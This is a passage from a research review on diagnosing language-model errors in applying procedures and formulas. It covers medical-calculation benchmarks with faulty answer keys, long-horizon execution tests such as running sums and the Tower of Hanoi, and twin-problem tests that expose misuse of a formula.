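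If a model fails without the formula and succeeds with it, it can carry out the method but hadn't come up with the formula on its own. This doesn't show whether the model never learned the formula or learned it but didn't retrieve it. Asking for the formula in a separate conversation can narrow this down.

A third possibility is that the model uses a valid version of a score, but not the one in the answer key. Several scores have more than one version, such as MELD and MELD 3.0 for liver disease. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues give a similar example with the Cockcroft–Gault equation. Without being given the formula or the values, a small model still wrote a program for the right equation, but it used the patient's actual weight of 61 kg where the benchmark used an ideal weight of 52.8 kg. Doctors have no agreed rule about which weight to use. In cases like this, supplying the specification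 mainly shows the model which convention the benchmark follows, rather than giving it a method it lacked.

Krohn-Grimberghe concludes that about 30 points of the benchmark's difficulty come from recalling formulas. There are several reasons to treat this as a rough estimate:

- The specification also reveals which calculator to use. This matters less than it seems to, because many of the questions already name the score they want. But the specification settles the version and lists the values to find, so it helps with more than recall.
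- Both models had access to Python without the formula as well, although he hadn't told them to use it. He suspects that GLM-4.6V sometimes did, which would explain why it beat the newer GLM-4.7 by 16 points. If a model used Python more often once it had a formula to type in, part of the gain came from better arithmetic.
- The open-book prompt also told the model to write down each value with its unit before answering, and the original prompt did not. That alone may have prevented some errors.

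*MedMCP-Calc* (2026) addresses the first of these problems with cases in which the model must choose the calculator from the clinical context, and it scores that choice separately. Such cases test for selection errors much better than questions that name the equation. The training environment in *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (Mao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) generates cases and includes the formula in a random share of the prompts, so researchers could compare a model's results with and without the formula while keeping everything else the same.

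Ocampo Osorio and colleagues ran a more controlled version of the open-book test on two older open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. In most conditions, they gave the models the correct values, so a failure to find those values in the note couldn't affect the result.

| What the model had | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The first 120 words of the note | 19.6% | 28.7% |
| The first 120 words and the correct values | 31.4% | 48.4% |
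| The first 250 words and the correct values | 29.2% | 49.8% |
| The whole note, the correct values and the formula | 72.0% | 83.5% |
| All of these, with a program doing the calculation | 75.3% | 90.5% |

The formula is the largest single factor. Between the third and fourth rows, the smaller model gains 43 points and the larger one 34, and neither had to find any values. The models also got a longer note in the fourth row, but this probably explains little of the gain, because the note was much less useful once the values were in the prompt.

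The first two rows are easier to misread because the model received only 120 words of each note, which often left out some of the values. Supplying the values raised the larger model's score by 20 points in that setting, but by only 8 points when the model received 250 words. So a large part of the apparent extraction problem was information that the model had never received.

The failures in the last row are the clearest application errors in any of these studies, because the model had the formula, the values and a computer to do the arithmetic. The researchers examined 60 of the larger model's wrong answers. In 32 it had used a wrong value or unit, typically by inventing an unnecessary conversion. In 24 it had taken a wrong branch, such as the row above or below the correct one in a scoring table, and in 4 it had translated the formula wrongly into code. Weaker models made far more errors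 even when given the formula and values. Mistral-7B, for example, got only 39.1% right.

Krohn-Grimberghe also took the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V had failed in the open-book test, even with the formula and the guidance, and gave them to GPT-5.2, a much stronger model with web search and other tools. GPT-5.2 solved 140 of them, so most of these cases had an answer that a model could reach. The result doesn't show what GLM-4.6V was missing, because GPT-5.2 was stronger overall and could also look things up.

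He judged that 29 of the last 58 failures were likely errors by GPT-5.2, a strong model, that 19 (about a third) came from faults in the answer key or the marking, and that 10 were too ambiguous to call. This split may favor the model, because he relied partly on GPT-5.2's own assessment of its answers.

Evaluators can run open-book tests in any field with explicit formulas, including atmospheric physics. But clinical formulas are short, so success with one is weak evidence that a model could follow a supplied procedure with hundreds of steps.

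### When the answer key is wrong

Both tests assume that the answer key is right. Krohn-Grimberghe checked the code behind all 55 calculators and found more than 20 faults, several of which had put wrong answers in the key. One fault was in the code for the Charlson index, which adds up points for a patient's illnesses. The code looked for liver disease under the misspelled name "liver_diease", so it gave no patient points for that illness.

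Suppose a patient should score 5, including one point for mild liver disease, but the answer key omits that point and lists 4. A model that answers 5 is then marked wrong. The key omits the liver points for every other patient with the disease too, so the model's scores for these patients always exceed the key's by exactly those points. One simple rule predicts all these "wrong" answers, just as one rule can predict the mistakes of a child with one of Brown and Burton's subtraction bugs. Comparing the two sets of answers shows only that the procedures differ, not which one is wrong.

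Other faults look like errors at a particular stage. Wang and colleagues removed 108 of the original cases before testing any models, and these show how easily an evaluator could be misled:

- The questions about the QTc interval, a measurement of the heartbeat, asked for seconds while the key was in milliseconds. A correct answer looks like a failure to convert units.
- The key for the Caprini score, which estimates the risk of blood clots, gave every woman a point meant for pregnancy and a few related conditions. A correct answer looks as if the model forgot to adjust for sex.
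- For 45 cases with negative answers, the key had the limits of the accepted range the wrong way round, such as a lower limit of −4 and an upper limit of −5. No number could pass.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) found that the problem was much larger than this. The original researchers had used GPT-4 to extract values from the notes, and many mistakes remained after medical professionals reviewed them. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have entered a haemoglobin reading as albumin, a different blood protein, at a level no living patient could have. Another question asked for the sodium correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was low. The correction isn't valid in that case, so a model should decline to calculate it, but a model that did so would have been marked wrong because the answer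 key required a number.

Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each answer five times without seeing the answer key, and kept the results on which the runs agreed. They estimate that at least 27% of the 1,047 original answers were wrong or impossible to calculate. Physicians then worked through 50 of the cases with the largest disagreements. Their answers matched the new ones in 37 cases and the original ones in 10. Because these cases were chosen for being disputed, the original key's overall accuracy is much higher than 10 out of 50. All five runs used the same model, so a misunderstanding they shared would have gone unnoticed.

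Even so, four leading models from early 2026 scored 16 to 23 points lower against the original key than against the corrected one. That gap is similar to the 19-point fall that Wang and colleagues attribute to hidden errors in reasoning. Wang and colleagues had removed only 10% of the cases, so some of GPT-4o's correct answers were probably still marked wrong because of the key when it scored 43.6%.

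The formula supplied in an open-book test can also be wrong. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues found that 28 of the 55 texts they had been giving their models were wrong or incomplete, so they corrected them and reran the tests. With the old texts, a model could have followed its instructions perfectly and still failed, which would have looked like an execution error. Errors in the supplied text can also help a model pass. Krohn-Grimberghe took his specifications from the benchmark's own code, so a model could pass by copying any fault that remained in both the specification and the answer key.

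Ocampo Osorio and colleagues found that newer guidelines had replaced four of the benchmark's 55 formulas, but the benchmark still scores the old ones as correct. The benchmark has also changed several times since late 2025, which makes scores from different studies hard to compare. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) therefore compares systems only on one fixed version of the data.

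A faulty answer key can even cause the errors it seems to reveal, because developers also train models on benchmark answers. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, one on the original answers and one on the recalculated ones. On the 50 cases physicians had worked through, the first copy scored 38.4% and the second 51.9%. Training rewarded the first copy for matching mistakes in the original answers, so some of its wrong answers may come from wrong rules it learned.

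Evaluators don't need to check every answer by hand, which would be too expensive for most of them. Ye and colleagues sent physicians only the cases in which repeated recalculations agreed with each other but not with the key. An evaluator who finds a model repeatedly making the same error should do this check first, because a fault in the key would produce the same pattern.

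## Giving the whole procedure and lengthening the task

An open-book test can require many more steps than a short clinical formula does. The evaluator gives the model a complete procedure and all the necessary facts, checks that it can do each step separately, and then lengthens the task. If the model gets single steps right almost every time but fails at 50 in a row, the failure must lie in execution, because the model had the method and the facts. For example, it may have lost track of an intermediate result or left out a step.

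This inference holds only if the steps stay easy as the task grows, the procedure leaves nothing to judgement, and the model has room to write its answer. Much of the disagreement about these tests is about whether they met these conditions.

### A running sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used about the simplest task that meets these requirements. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first four words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31), "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the correct totals are 88, 57, −7 and −39.

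In the tests, models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3 families had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones that were just as good at a single step.

Sinha and colleagues then tested the parts of the task separately. Over many turns, the models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they were given each number and only had to add it to the running total, but much faster on the full task. So the models struggled mostly with keeping the total up to date while also looking up numbers, and testing only lookup and addition would have missed this.

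A few errors were in format. Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote a whole equation, such as "39 + 51 = 90", in the answer space. The researchers counted this as wrong because they had forbidden the model to show its working, but it is hardly evidence that the model couldn't add.

### From the accuracy of a step to the length of a task

A simple formula shows how far a model should get. Let p be the probability that it does one step correctly. Suppose that p is the same at every step, that errors are independent of each other, and that the model never corrects a mistake. The probability of getting H steps right in a row is then p multiplied by itself H times. To find the length at which the model succeeds with probability s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

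p^H = s, so H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues call H the horizon length. Rounded to the nearest step, it comes to:

| Accuracy of one step | Steps at a 50% chance of success | Steps at a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete tasks about ten times as long. A short test can barely distinguish a model with 99% accuracy per step from one with 99.9%, but on a 300-step task the first would succeed about 5% of the time and the second about 74%.

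The formula also explains how a model can get most steps of an algorithm right and still fail most complete runs. *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (2026) reports results for two small models on Borůvka's algorithm, which finds the links with the smallest total weight that connect all the points in a network. The models got about 93% of the steps right but only 21% and 25% of the complete runs, which is what the formula gives for runs of about 20 steps.

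The running-sum results don't fit a constant step accuracy. At a constant 99%, Qwen3-32B should have reached 69 turns before half its runs contained an error. Instead, more than half contained one within 15 turns, which implies an average step accuracy of about 95% or less, although the model was nearly perfect at the start. Sinha and colleagues confirmed that accuracy fell during the run. They checked whether the model correctly updated its own previous total at each turn, even if that total was already wrong, so that earlier mistakes weren't counted again.

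Accuracy can also collapse suddenly. Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, asked more than 100 language model versions to count repeated symbols, such as a row of a's. The models counted exactly up to some limit and then began guessing, often choosing round numbers like 500 or 1,000. Versions that reasoned at length used many more tokens but did little better.

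Dai and Fan conclude that the models count with a limited supply of internal states, like someone counting on their fingers, rather than by following a rule. This may be right, but identical symbols also make it unusually hard to keep one's place, and for several models the limit moved when the researchers changed the symbol or the separator. Either way, perfect scores on short tasks don't show that a model will manage longer ones, so an evaluator has to test tasks of the length they care about.

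### Errors that breed errors

Accuracy might fall during a run because the conversation gets longer or because mistakes build up in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, kept the length the same, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with no errors in the record, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Each increase in the share of wrong answers lowered it further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct record but got worse after a faulty one. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, this is good evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones.

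They think the model makes further errors because it was trained to predict the next token, and a conversation full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one. They call this self-conditioning and think something similar also happens in many long runs where agents fail.

Other tasks provide similar evidence. In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, Kutomanov (2026) cites an experiment by Amit and colleagues with single long answers. When 15% of the earlier part of an answer was wrong, only about half of what followed was right.

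In a long task, a slip is harder to tell from a systematic error because it can cause many more errors. If a model first slips at turn 12, someone who looks only at turns 50 to 100 could easily conclude that it never had the method. The first error in a run is therefore much more informative than the total number of errors.

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model writes a long trace before each answer. Its accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The reason could be the reinforcement learning used to train that mode, which rewards correct answers instead of likely text. It could also be that the software removes old traces from the conversation, and the new ones don't refer to earlier answers. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

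Deleting old turns helped the non-thinking models, but that works only when the next step doesn't need those turns. Telling models to check their previous total was less successful. It helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the available space, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

Thinking also let models do far more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of words all at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 handled at most six words. With it, DeepSeek-R1 handled more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432, and OpenAI's GPT-5 handled 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

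### Skipped steps and early answers

In a larger study, accuracy fell steeply even in models trained to reason. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models two numbers and a list of arithmetic steps. In one example, the numbers are 5 and 8, and the steps are to add them (13), multiply by 8 (104), divide by 8 (13), subtract 8 (5) and multiply by 8 (40). Average accuracy fell from 63% on lists of 5 steps to 20% on lists of 95. It also fell by 24 points when steps could use values from up to seven steps back instead of just the latest one.

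These averages shouldn't go into the horizon formula because they combine models that differed so much. A 63% success rate over five steps implies about 91% per step, and at that rate a model would complete 95 steps only about once in 6,500 attempts. The actual figure was one in five. Two of the models were right about 2% of the time overall, which lowered the average even for short lists, while the best was right 60% of the time and kept the average for long lists from falling as far.

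Some of the steps also got harder. Repeated multiplication produced answers as large as 10^190, and the models had to match the answer key to three decimal places. Accuracy was about 35 points higher for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division. Panda and colleagues found no consistent link across models between the size of the answer and failure, so large numbers can't explain all the failures. But the fall from 63% to 20% still reflects both more steps and harder steps.

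Many of the failures were missing answers rather than wrong calculations. The share of replies with a readable answer fell by 25 points between the shortest and longest lists, which could account for more than half of the 43-point drop. Models also wrote out fewer steps than the list contained, and for two of them the share of replies with the right number of steps fell by more than 50 points. They almost never followed a wrong first answer with a correct one.

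A model that skips steps may not be failing at the procedure. The prompt included instructions both to show every step and to output only the tagged answer, so a model that gave just the answer followed one instruction and broke the other. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often did this, and it had the highest accuracy of the 15 models.

Skipping can be harmless in the example above, since multiplying by 8 and then dividing by 8 changes nothing. Someone who notices this can get 40 without ever calculating 104. That is fine for a user who wants only the result, but not for an auditor who needs a record of each step. (The prompt did forbid reinterpreting or optimising the steps.)

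If a model skips steps and gets the answer wrong, we can't tell whether it couldn't do them or didn't try. An evaluator could find out by requiring a value for every step, removing any instruction that conflicts with this, and running the same problems again. If the missing steps now appear and are correct, the model could carry out the procedure and only needed a clearer prompt. If they appear but are wrong, the model is making mistakes in carrying out the procedure.

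### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about execution concerns puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023.

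The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point, the models began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of space left. Including the algorithm in the prompt didn't improve accuracy, and the collapse came at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues take this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' ability to follow logical steps.

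In medical calculation, by contrast, supplying the formula helped a lot. The models probably already had the algorithm for such a famous puzzle, so the prompt gave them nothing new. To address this objection, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with a less familiar puzzle, in which red and blue checkers swap sides. Supplying the algorithm made no meaningful difference there either.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests had confused reasoning with practical limits. (Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing.) He made three main objections:

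- A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks. Models sometimes also stop on purpose to avoid a very long answer.
- Some of the puzzles about crossing a river had no solution.
- When he asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

The objection about space fails for most of the results. Lawsen estimates that 8 disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and he accepts in his corrected version that the collapse comes well before the limit. He argues instead that models stop early by choice. But a model that merely stopped early would leave a list that was correct up to that point. Shojaee and colleagues checked each move with a simulator and found that the first error typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves for 8 disks, and within about the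 first 100 moves for 10 disks. They have since dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks.

Lawsen was right that some of the river crossings were impossible. In this puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that the puzzle can be solved only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is no more than twice the boat's capacity, minus one. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs. The original study used a boat for three with six or more pairs and counted every answer as a failure, which is the same kind of fault as a wrong answer key.

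Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases and pointed out that models already failed with three pairs, which needs only 11 crossings. That failure is real, but it doesn't show that the models misapplied a method, because they may not have had one. The researchers didn't report giving them an algorithm for this puzzle.

Lawsen's programs show that the models could state the method for the Tower of Hanoi, but not that they could carry it out by hand. This evidence is still useful, because a model that can state the algorithm and does no better when given it is probably failing at execution. Sinha and colleagues reach the same conclusion because the models start out following the correct plan. Whether such a failure counts as a failure to reason depends mostly on how "reason" is defined.

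A constant, independent chance of error on each move can't explain the collapse, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks. If that means 95% of attempts, the same error rate per move would still let it solve 8 disks about 65% of the time, but the solutions in its traces at that size were almost all wrong. In one comparison, it made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, but after more than 100 moves with 10. The rule for each move is the same in both puzzles, so the model apparently executed the longer one worse from early on. The shorter traces suggest that part of the problem was a lack of effort rather than ability.

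Randomness in sampling isn't the main cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, it still collapsed at 8 disks. With sampling, 18% of its attempts at that size succeeded.

### Doing one step at a time

If a model fails because it has to do many steps in one run, splitting the run up should help. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that gave each move in the Tower of Hanoi to a separate call to a model. The system used voting among repeated answers and discarded answers that showed signs of trouble. With 20 disks the puzzle needs 1,048,575 moves, and the system made all of them correctly.

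This is strong evidence that the model could make single moves correctly and that the length of the run caused the failures. It doesn't show that a model could make a million moves unaided, because the surrounding software kept track of the disks and the votes removed errors. For a puzzle with a known algorithm, having the model write a program would also take far less computation.

Separate calls can also help with diagnosis. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model only the current position and asks for both the next move and the resulting position, which distinguishes two errors that a list of moves alone can't. If the move is wrong, the model has misapplied the strategy, and if the move is right but the resulting position is wrong, it has lost track of the disks.

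### A wrong choice followed consistently

Most written procedures, unlike puzzles and sums, require some judgement. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (Soni, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on two real sets of rules. In 1,000 cases, the model had to turn a hospital discharge summary into the exact set of diagnosis codes, using manuals of more than 3,000 pages. In 200 others, it had to calculate the offence level that US federal sentencing guidelines assign to a crime. Across four ways of giving GPT-5 access to the rules, its best results were 1% of the coding cases and 15.5% of the sentencing cases exactly right.

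The coding score makes performance look worse than it is, because a case had 13 codes on average and one wrong or missing code made the whole answer wrong. The answer key came from hospital coders, who don't always agree with each other, and the study had no human comparison. But GPT-5 found at most 37% of the correct codes, which disagreement between coders is unlikely to explain.

The researchers looked for the first visible error in 50 failed attempts. In 38 of them, the model had lost overall consistency. In the coding cases, this usually meant choosing the wrong term or family of codes early on and then continuing sensibly from there. Seven attempts stopped too soon, and five left out something the rules required.

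An early wrong choice of this kind is a selection error, even though the model had the whole manual. When a patient comes into hospital for chemotherapy, for example, the rules require the code for the chemotherapy visit to come first, followed by the code for the cancer. A model that starts from the cancer can look up every later code correctly and still get the case wrong. Checking those later steps might not reveal the error, because each follows from the one before. Supplying a procedure therefore isolates execution only if the procedure also specifies where to start and which branch to take.

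A model may also choose a good method and then abandon it. *AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 3,000 new problems covering 27 algorithms, and each prompt names the algorithm to use. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 92% on simple methods such as exhaustive search, but 49% on methods such as dynamic programming, which builds up a solution from a table of answers to smaller problems. Sun and colleagues report that in many wrong answers, a model had designed a correct algorithm but dropped it partway through to look for a better one.

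If so, these models had the method and passed over it, which is also a selection error. But the paper's example is not very convincing, because the formula that the model abandons, as printed, contains undefined quantities, so changing course may have been sensible. Replies were also limited to 32,000 tokens, and filling in a large table by hand takes a lot of space, so some models may have had good reason to look for something shorter.

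Sun and colleagues blame reinforcement learning for discouraging the predictable symbols, such as brackets and numbers, that these tables need. They found such symbols near where models changed strategy, but that doesn't show the symbols caused the change. Testing this would require changing the training.

### Rules that conflict with habit

A supplied rule may also contradict what the model learned in training. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on short programs, giving them formal rules for what each instruction does. With the usual rules, the best models predicted the final result up to 90% of the time. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 points when the researchers altered the rules and made the programs more complex. When models had to apply the rules throughout a long run, the best score was 35%.

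The high scores under the usual rules are weak evidence that a model follows the rules in its prompt, because it could get the same answers from memory. Changing the rules separates these two explanations. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) uses a simpler task, in which the model only has to say whether a program will run and, if not, which rule it breaks. In some versions a plus sign means subtraction. Under that rule 7 + 2 is 5, so a model that answers 9 is probably still adding, while one that answers 4 has more likely made a mistake in subtracting. As with bugs in children's subtraction, the wrong answer shows which rule the model used.

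Models can also apply a new rule where it doesn't belong. Kutomanov gave seven models a text of random words and a list of replacements to make, then checked every word of the result. He distinguished between three errors, which were losing one's place in the text, making a replacement wrongly, and changing a word that no rule mentioned. Dipankar Sarkar's independent analysis of earlier results from GPT-4o mini had found that in 66% of the answers with unwanted changes, all the required replacements were correct. A test that checked only those replacements would have given these answers full marks.

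### The newest models

Recent models still do worse as tasks get longer, although they start from a much higher level. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one of its tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short sequences. Its scores fell much less when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding software. The decline therefore depends partly on the tools around the model, and a result from one set-up may not hold in another.

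*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests models on simulated scientific investigations. A strong model with a high reasoning setting solved most of the short investigations but only 8 of 14 with eight stages, while a reference program solved 13 of 14. In a trial of even longer investigations, the model failed 32 times. In 29 of those failures it wrote fewer notes than its notebook had room for, and in the other three it filled the notebook only after it could no longer see the readings it needed.

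Neither test supplies the complete procedure, so poor planning may account for some of the decline. Because notebook space went unused, an evaluator should require the model to record each intermediate result as it goes, and check whether it still fails, before concluding that it can't carry out a long procedure.

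## Changing the problem so that the usual method fails

A model that uses a method on a problem where it doesn't hold has made a selection error, even if it gets every step right. Asking the model to state the method or checking its arithmetic won't reveal this error. Putting the right method in the prompt hides the error, because the model no longer has to choose one.

Evaluators can expose selection errors with twin problems, which differ in one fact that determines whether the usual method applies or whether a solution exists at all. If a model solves the twin where the usual method applies and answers the other with exactly the value that method would give, it can carry out the method but has probably used it where it doesn't apply. Similarly, a three-column subtraction exposes the students VanLehn described who always borrow from the leftmost column.

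### Small changes to competition problems

In an early demonstration, *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 PhD students change 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American school competitions. Each problem was changed in two ways. The simple change, usually to a number, left the original method valid. The hard change stayed close to the original wording but made the original method fail. The 18 models tested were not allowed to use tools, because a short search program would have solved many of the problems.

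OpenAI's o1-mini got 94% of the original problems right, 95% of the simple changes and 78% of the hard ones. GPT-4o got 67%, 62% and 39%. All 18 models did worse on the hard changes than on the originals.

These drops alone don't show that the models misapplied the old method, because the hard changes also required harder mathematics. Huang and colleagues therefore read some of the wrong answers. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The probability that the three are sitting together is 1/12, since 10 of the 120 possible trios are neighbours. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must be sitting next to both the first and the third. The middle person of the trio must therefore present second, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude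 3.5 Sonnet correctly reasoned that all three must be sitting together, but answered 1/12.

Claude solved this problem in half of 20 attempts, and the researchers attribute 30% of its mistakes to the old reasoning. They read 20 errors and estimate that reusing memorised material caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's. These figures are rough, and they cover more than errors in selecting a method. For example, one original problem asked for every number that satisfied an equation, and the changed version asked only for the smallest. The method o1-mini used was sound and it correctly found 10 and 13, but it reported both instead of just 10.

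The researchers also showed each model the original problem with its solution. This helped nearly all the models on problems with simple changes. On those with hard changes, it led the larger models to correct many errors but also to make many new ones, so most models gained less than five points overall. A worked example can therefore cause a selection error, and evaluators who include one in an open-book test should check that its method fits the problem being tested.

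Any change to a problem can lower scores, even one that leaves the method valid. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores fell after inserting irrelevant sentences containing numbers, which can lead to input errors. Without a control like the simple changes in MATH-Perturb, a researcher could easily mistake such a drop for evidence of selection errors.

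### Four versions of one problem

Even a clear selection error has two possible causes. The model may not have noticed that the usual formula fails, or it may have had no other formula to use. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, designed a test to separate them. They chose 72 physical mechanisms from atmospheric and environmental science, each with a standard formula, a limit beyond which that formula fails, and a replacement. They then wrote four versions of a problem about each mechanism:

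- **Valid:** the standard formula holds.
- **Invalid:** one quantity has moved past the limit, so the formula fails.
- **Invalid with a warning:** an added sentence tells the model that the standard treatment doesn't hold, but not what replaces it.
- **Invalid with the formula:** an added sentence gives the replacement.

One mechanism is the warming effect of carbon dioxide. Its radiative forcing is the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that a rise in concentration from C₀ to C traps. If S is the forcing per part per million at the starting concentration, the two formulas are:

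Standard: forcing = S × (C − C₀)

Replacement: forcing = S × C₀ × ln(C / C₀)

Each added part per million has slightly less effect than the one before, but the standard formula, which is linear, treats them all as equal. Starting from 280 parts per million, S is about 0.0191. For a rise to 285, the standard and correct formulas give 0.096 and 0.095, and either answer would pass because the test allows a 5% margin. For a doubling to 560, the standard formula gives 0.0191 × 280, or 5.35, while the correct value is 5.35 × ln 2, or 3.71. A model that answers 5.35 has almost certainly used the standard formula.

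Ran and colleagues kept a problem only if the two formulas agreed to within 2% in the valid version and differed by at least 15% in the invalid one. Every version contained all the quantities that the replacement formula needs, so a model couldn't fail for lack of information. Models answered by writing a program that a computer then ran, which left little room for arithmetic errors.

A model's results on the four versions form a pattern, and each pattern has a different likely explanation:

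| Valid | Invalid | Invalid with a warning | Invalid with the formula | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Right | The model chooses correctly, or always uses the more general formula |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right | It has the replacement but didn't notice that it was needed |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | It can use the replacement but didn't come up with it |
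| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | It can't use the replacement, or ignored it |
| Wrong | Any result | Any result | Any result | It struggles with the basic problem, so the other results reveal little about selection |

A perfect score doesn't prove that the model checks validity conditions. The logarithmic formula is right for both small and large rises, so a model that always uses it can get full marks without checking the size of the rise. For many practical purposes this doesn't matter.

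A model that succeeds only when given the replacement formula has made a selection error by using the standard formula where it doesn't hold. It may also lack the replacement, or just fail to recall it, as in the medical open-book tests.

One set of four answers is also too little evidence, because any of them could be a slip. Ran and colleagues used 20 sets of numbers for each mechanism.

### Results of the four-version test

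They tested nine open models, seven of them both with and without thinking, for 16 set-ups in total. Accuracy was 13 to 57 points lower on the invalid version than on the valid one. Between 32% and 69% of the wrong answers to the invalid version were within 2% of the value from the standard formula. The right answer was at least 15% away from that value, so chance can't plausibly explain that many matches. The remaining wrong answers must have had other causes, such as a different wrong formula or a mistake with units.

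Giving the models the replacement closed most of the gap, bringing their accuracy to between 8 points below and 14 points above their accuracy on the valid version. The warning alone raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 8.4 points. So the most common pattern was probably the one in the third row of the table, where the model can use the right formula but doesn't come up with it, even after a warning.

Many of the failures were systematic, since different models tended to fail on the same mechanisms. For seven mechanisms, including the forcing from methane and the evaporation of a falling raindrop, every open model that could solve the valid version failed. These mechanisms require particular formulas that are hard to work out on the spot.

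Other mechanisms depend less on recall. The standard formula for snowmelt assumes that all the heat reaching the snow melts it. If the snow is below freezing, some of the heat must first warm it, and in one example this cuts the melt from 38.9 mm to 28.2 mm. Someone who had never seen the corrected formula could still derive it. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model checks its assumptions should prefer problems like this one, because a failure is less likely to come from a gap in knowledge. (Repeated sampling and training gave more evidence of such gaps, since small models rarely learned by practice alone a mechanism they had never once solved.)

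Larger models and longer traces didn't reliably reduce the drop in performance from the valid version to the invalid one. Thinking cut the drop from 28 points to 13 for Gemma 4 31B but increased it from 31 to 53 for Qwen3-8B. Thinking may still have helped Qwen3-8B on the invalid version if it helped more on the valid one.

The strongest models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M3, scored 12 to 32 points lower on the mechanisms with thinking off. Ran and colleagues also used a related set of 46 textbook problems, each with one condition changed so that the original method fails. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash got 97% to 99% of these right with thinking on, but DeepSeek V4 Flash got 56.5% with it off.

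DeepSeek is the same network with thinking on or off, so it could find the right method for most of the textbook problems it failed. Those failures were errors in using what it had, and a user can fix them by turning thinking on. We can't assume the same holds for the 72 mechanisms, because frontier models were tested on those with thinking off.

The drop is also smaller on problems that the researchers didn't write around a tempting formula. On a separate set of 54 textbook problems, the open models' scores fell about 13 points more when a change made the method invalid than when it left the method valid. This result better indicates how often selection errors occur in ordinary work, because the 72 mechanisms emphasise fairly uncommon formulas.

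### Judging a formula invalid and using it anyway

The warning might have failed because the models treated it as false, so Ran and colleagues also asked DeepSeek V4 Flash, alongside each problem, whether the standard formula held. It answered "no" for 32% of the problems where the formula failed and 6% of those where it held. It therefore missed most of the failures, but did clearly better than guessing.

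DeepSeek's judgement of whether the standard formula was valid seems to have had little effect on its mistakes. Among the invalid problems it got wrong, its answer matched the formula 52% of the time when it had called the formula valid and 53% of the time when it had called it invalid.

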